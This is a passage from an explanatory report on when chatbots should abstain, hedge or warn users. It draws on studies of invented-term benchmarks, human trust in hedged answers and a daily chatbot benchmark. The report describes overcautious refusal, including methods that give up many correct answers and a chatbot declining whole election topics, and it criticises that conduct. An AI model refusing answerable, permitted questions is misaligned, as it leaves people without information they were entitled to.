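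Instructions improved abstention with little loss of accuracy. On six of the models, adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. Planting documents that said a question was unanswerable raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search tool ranked them too low.

### Invented terms and events

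In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models abstain when asked about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. They counted how often models answered instead of abstaining.

Six widely used open-weight models wrongly accepted 16.2% of the invented terms when asked whether the terms existed, and answered 33.4% of questions about what they meant. The gap was larger for GPT-OSS-20B with low reasoning, which accepted only 4% of the terms when asked directly but answered 55% of questions about when they originated. Asking about a term as if it exists can therefore lead a model to make up an answer about a term it would otherwise reject.

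Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models were not always safer. When asked where invented events and other entities were located, Qwen3-14B answered 16% of the time and Qwen3-32B answered 43% of the time. Models specialised in medicine or law did better than their general versions in one case and worse in two.

These results are also relevant to real but obscure subjects. Across eight models, the abstention rate for invented names correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare real names, but only at 0.32 with the rate for common ones. A model that invents a date for a nonexistent festival may well invent one for a small museum. The models are mostly small, and all are older than the leading models of late 2026. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained correctly, probably because the search found nothing.

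An abstention can contain false information. A model may say it doesn't know a term, then suggest a similar one and describe it wrongly. Of 64 abstentions that researchers read, 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23, or 17.2% of all 64, contained something false or nonexistent. A test that gives such replies full credit for abstaining overstates how safe they are.

### The cost of declining too often

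The models that most often declined to answer questions about things Jung and Gonen had made up also tended to decline more questions about common, real things. Tests that contain only unanswerable questions can't detect this problem and would give the top rank to the model that declines most often.

In the SimpleQA experiment with scoring hidden, the consistency check removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro. The check was therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a right answer did good. For the other three models, the threshold was between about a quarter and two-fifths. Few people who need a correct founding year would put the harm of a wrong one below these thresholds. R-Tuning on the maths problems gave up about 81 right answers per 100 to avoid 10 wrong ones, which would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer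 did more than eight times as much harm as a right answer did good.

Kalai and colleagues raise the objection that users rarely state a penalty. This calculation partly resolves it, because a developer doesn't need an exact figure to see that some methods are worth using for nearly everyone. But the objection still applies to closer decisions. A model may follow a stated penalty perfectly and still fail to treat a wrong load limit for a lift as more dangerous than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this with hidden penalties that match the seriousness of each question, although they admit that the harms are hard to assess.

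A company that builds a chatbot for pharmacists or engineers can state a high penalty for wrong answers in the chatbot's instructions. A general chatbot has less information about how much a mistake would matter. If someone asks when a museum opened without mentioning that they are about to order a plaque with the date on it, the model has to use the default penalty its developer chose.

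## Warning users about unreliable answers

Once a system can detect doubtful answers, its developer still has to decide what to show users. The table shows six options, using an answer about a museum's founding year as the example.

| Form of warning | Example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I don't know when the museum opened. |
| Hedge in words | I'm not sure, but it seems to have opened in 1887. |
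| Numerical confidence | 1887 (confidence: 40%) |
| Stated reason | I found no source for the year, so 1887 is a guess. |
| Account of a disagreement | The museum's website gives 1887, but a local history gives 1891. |
| General disclaimer | AI can make mistakes. Check important information. |

A general disclaimer appears with every answer, so it can't help people tell a reliable answer about a capital city from a doubtful one about a museum. The other five kinds of warning can, if the system uses them selectively and people understand them.

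### What people infer from a plain answer

Without a specific warning, people have to judge an answer by how it is written, and they do this badly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested 301 people in the United States with answers from three models that are now old. Each person read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated how likely each was to be right. The models' own confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The estimates of people who read ordinary explanations had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60.

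Other participants read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of how confident the model was. Their estimates were higher when the wording was more confident. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and a bare statement of about nine words least, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors.

To see how accurate wording would affect people's judgments, the researchers kept only the estimates from cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people judged the models' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

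But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Most of them had no specialist knowledge, so even when a warning made them doubt an answer, they had little basis for choosing a better one.

### Hedges in words

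A hedge may be more useful to people who can look for a better answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The third saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

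First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. First-person hedges also prompted more checking, with people reporting that they searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact words that introduce it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, but the 40-point gap between "pretty" and "quite" is still hard to attribute to chance. A developer who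 converts confidence scores into phrases therefore has to test how people interpret them.

### When to hedge and when to decline

Hedges can also make people reject right answers. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct in Kim and colleagues' study, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
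| Plain answer, no hedges on any question | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Plain answer, first-person hedges on other questions | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Answer with a first-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Plain answer, impersonal hedges on other questions | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Answer with an impersonal hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |

When the AI was right, people scored 3 points lower with a first-person hedge than with plain answers in the same group, and when it was wrong, they scored 8.4 points higher. With the impersonal hedge, people scored 11.7 points lower when the AI was right and 15.2 points higher when it was wrong.

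We can use these figures to estimate roughly when each response is best, if we assume that people who get a refusal do as well as those who had no AI. A plain answer is then best if it is more than about 74% likely to be right, a first-person hedge between about 53% and 74%, and a refusal below about 53%. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, for example, the choice hardly matters, because people would end up with the correct answer 74% of the time after a hedge and 73% after either a plain answer or a refusal.

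The study is too small to set these cutoffs precisely, and within each group the overall difference in accuracy between hedged and plain answers was not statistically significant. The people without AI searched the web for 93% of the questions, and users who get a refusal may not search as often. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, so the cutoffs should be higher when a mistake would do more harm, such as when someone is ordering an engraved plaque.

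A developer can also make a chatbot refuse questions on certain topics. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes a test of three chatbots with 100 questions in the two weeks before the July 2024 UK general election. Google's Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. Refusing a whole topic prevents errors about rules that have changed, but it can withhold facts that the model would almost certainly get right, such as the date of the election.

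### Percentages and highlighted words

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than a phrase. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users in the United States. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some took the number as the probability that the reply was right, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. If a reply lists ten facts and gives a confidence of 80%, one reader may conclude that two of the facts are wrong, and another that all ten are probably right.

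The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one right or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or a percentage (85% or 30%), some saw sources, with or without a sentence about how far they agreed, and some saw no indicator. The indicators had small effects on how accurate the answer seemed and how much people trusted the chatbot, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever indicator they saw.

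A small effect on first impressions may still be worth having, because users may never revise them. Someone who asks when a small museum opened, for example, may never find out whether the answer was right.

A single score also can't show which part of a reply is doubtful. A system may be right about a museum's town but wrong about its founding year. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed warnings on 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that got half of them wrong. One group saw a score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no scores.

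More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no scores, perhaps because the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them. Those who saw scores for each step checked less on the web themselves. No format reliably made people's answers more accurate. The researchers used the model's real scores, which were often too high when it was wrong, so better scores might have helped more.

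Warnings can also lead people to reject correct answers. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

### What chatbots do in practice

All these experiments used answers that researchers had prepared in advance. In October 2026, Full Fact published the first results of its benchmark, which tests what leading chatbots tell the public. Its staff asked the chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, or about 1,540 answers per chatbot. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The staff assessed the answers by hand against five criteria:

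- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
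- Civic responsibility: whether answers on important public questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive topics. But some answers presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations.

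Those two failures call for different warnings. An outdated figure needs a date, so that the user knows which period to check. A rule that applies only in England needs a note saying so. "I'm not sure" would be misleading there, because the rule itself isn't in doubt.

A vague hedge can also hide an outdated fact. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* describes a chatbot reply that donors "typically" had to be declared above £7,500 for parties and £1,500 for individual candidates. The figure for candidates was right, but the one for parties had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. "Typically" suggests exceptions, not that the rule has changed. Dating the figures would have given the user a reason to check them.

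Twenty-two questions are too few to show how often chatbots make such mistakes in general, but asking them every day reveals changes that a single test would miss. Full Fact titled its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, and a user who asks only on Sunday cannot see that the answer later changed.

### How warnings can backfire

Users may learn to ignore warnings that appear too often. Villavicencio and colleagues note that the major chatbots all carry general disclaimers, yet people often accept wrong answers without checking. The disclaimers may still have some effect, since people might check even less without them. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which says that people follow wrong advice partly because they overlook signs of error and partly because they think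 the system's judgement is better than their own.

Warnings based on confidence scores would also have to be frequent. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, the model had to withhold 62 of 100 answers to reach a 5% error rate. If it attached warnings to those answers instead, 39 of the 62 warnings would be on correct answers. Users who checked a few of the flagged answers might reasonably stop checking. None of the experiments can show how quickly this would happen, because each lasted only one session.

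Hedging can also protect the provider more than the user. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in Kim and colleagues' study, most thought the system had been unable to answer the question, but a few thought it was trying to avoid liability or that its developer had restricted medical advice.

Providers also have a commercial reason to choose the weaker wording. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to use the system was 3.25 without hedges, 2.91 with first-person hedges, and 3.36 with impersonal hedges, which is no worse than without any. A company that wants to look careful without losing users would therefore be tempted to write "It's not clear", even though that wording did less to improve people's answers. One way to judge a warning is by whether it gives the user something to check, as "I have no information after June" does and "AI can make mistakes" doesn't.

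A third danger is that people will trust any answer that comes without a warning. Kim and colleagues' overall results don't show this effect, although one participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." When an unhedged answer was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges on other questions gave the correct answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for people who saw impersonal hedges and 33.0% for people who saw no hedges. If anything, first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful with unhedged answers too.

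But the hedges in that experiment appeared at random, so people had no reason to trust an answer more because it lacked one. They would have a reason if a chatbot's warnings usually proved justified, but outdated answers often look confident too, as Elbadry and colleagues found. A system that warns about museums only when it is unsure, and never about coaches, could lead its users to trust an outdated answer about a coach. It therefore needs to warn about facts that change often, even when the model's confidence is high.

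### Choosing a warning for each question

First-person hedges have the best evidence, since they improved people's answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people could look things up. Percentages and labels slightly affect first impressions, and people interpret them in conflicting ways. Shading uncertain words may do harm. The evidence for refusing to answer is only indirect, and comes from how well people did without AI when the AI would have been wrong.

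None of these studies directly tested giving users a reason for doubt, such as "this may have changed since June" or an account of a disagreement among experts. Warren and colleagues came closest, with a message that few sources gave the same instructions and a suggestion to check a trusted gardening resource. The main argument for giving a reason is that people can use it to check the answer. Someone who learns that the coach may have changed can look for recent news, but wouldn't know to do that from a 70% confidence score alone.

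The wording of a warning affects what people think the problem is. In Kim and colleagues' study, 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's limits, versus 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% versus 41%). So "I couldn't find the year" suits the museum question, where the answer exists but the system lacks it, while "Experts disagree" suits the drinking question, which a better search would not settle.

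The replies below are for cases where the system can't search the web or its search found nothing useful. The details about the museum and the club are invented.

| Question | Suitable reply |
|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris. |
| When did the museum open? | I'm not sure. It may have been 1887, but I have no source for that. The museum itself should be able to confirm the year. |
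| Who coaches the club? | Lindqvist was the coach in June 2026, but I have no later information. Check the club's website, because this may have changed. |
| Does moderate drinking harm the heart? | Experts disagree. Many studies found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers. But some of the non-drinkers may have quit because they were already ill, so those studies don't show that drinking protects the heart. |

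The reply about the capital has no warning, so that warnings stay rare enough for users to notice. The system should leave out the year and only suggest asking the museum if it thinks 1887 is less than about 50% likely to be right, or if the user mentions an engraved plaque. The reply about the coach includes a date, however confident the model is about Lindqvist. The reply about drinking begins with the disagreement because it is the longest, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it is right.
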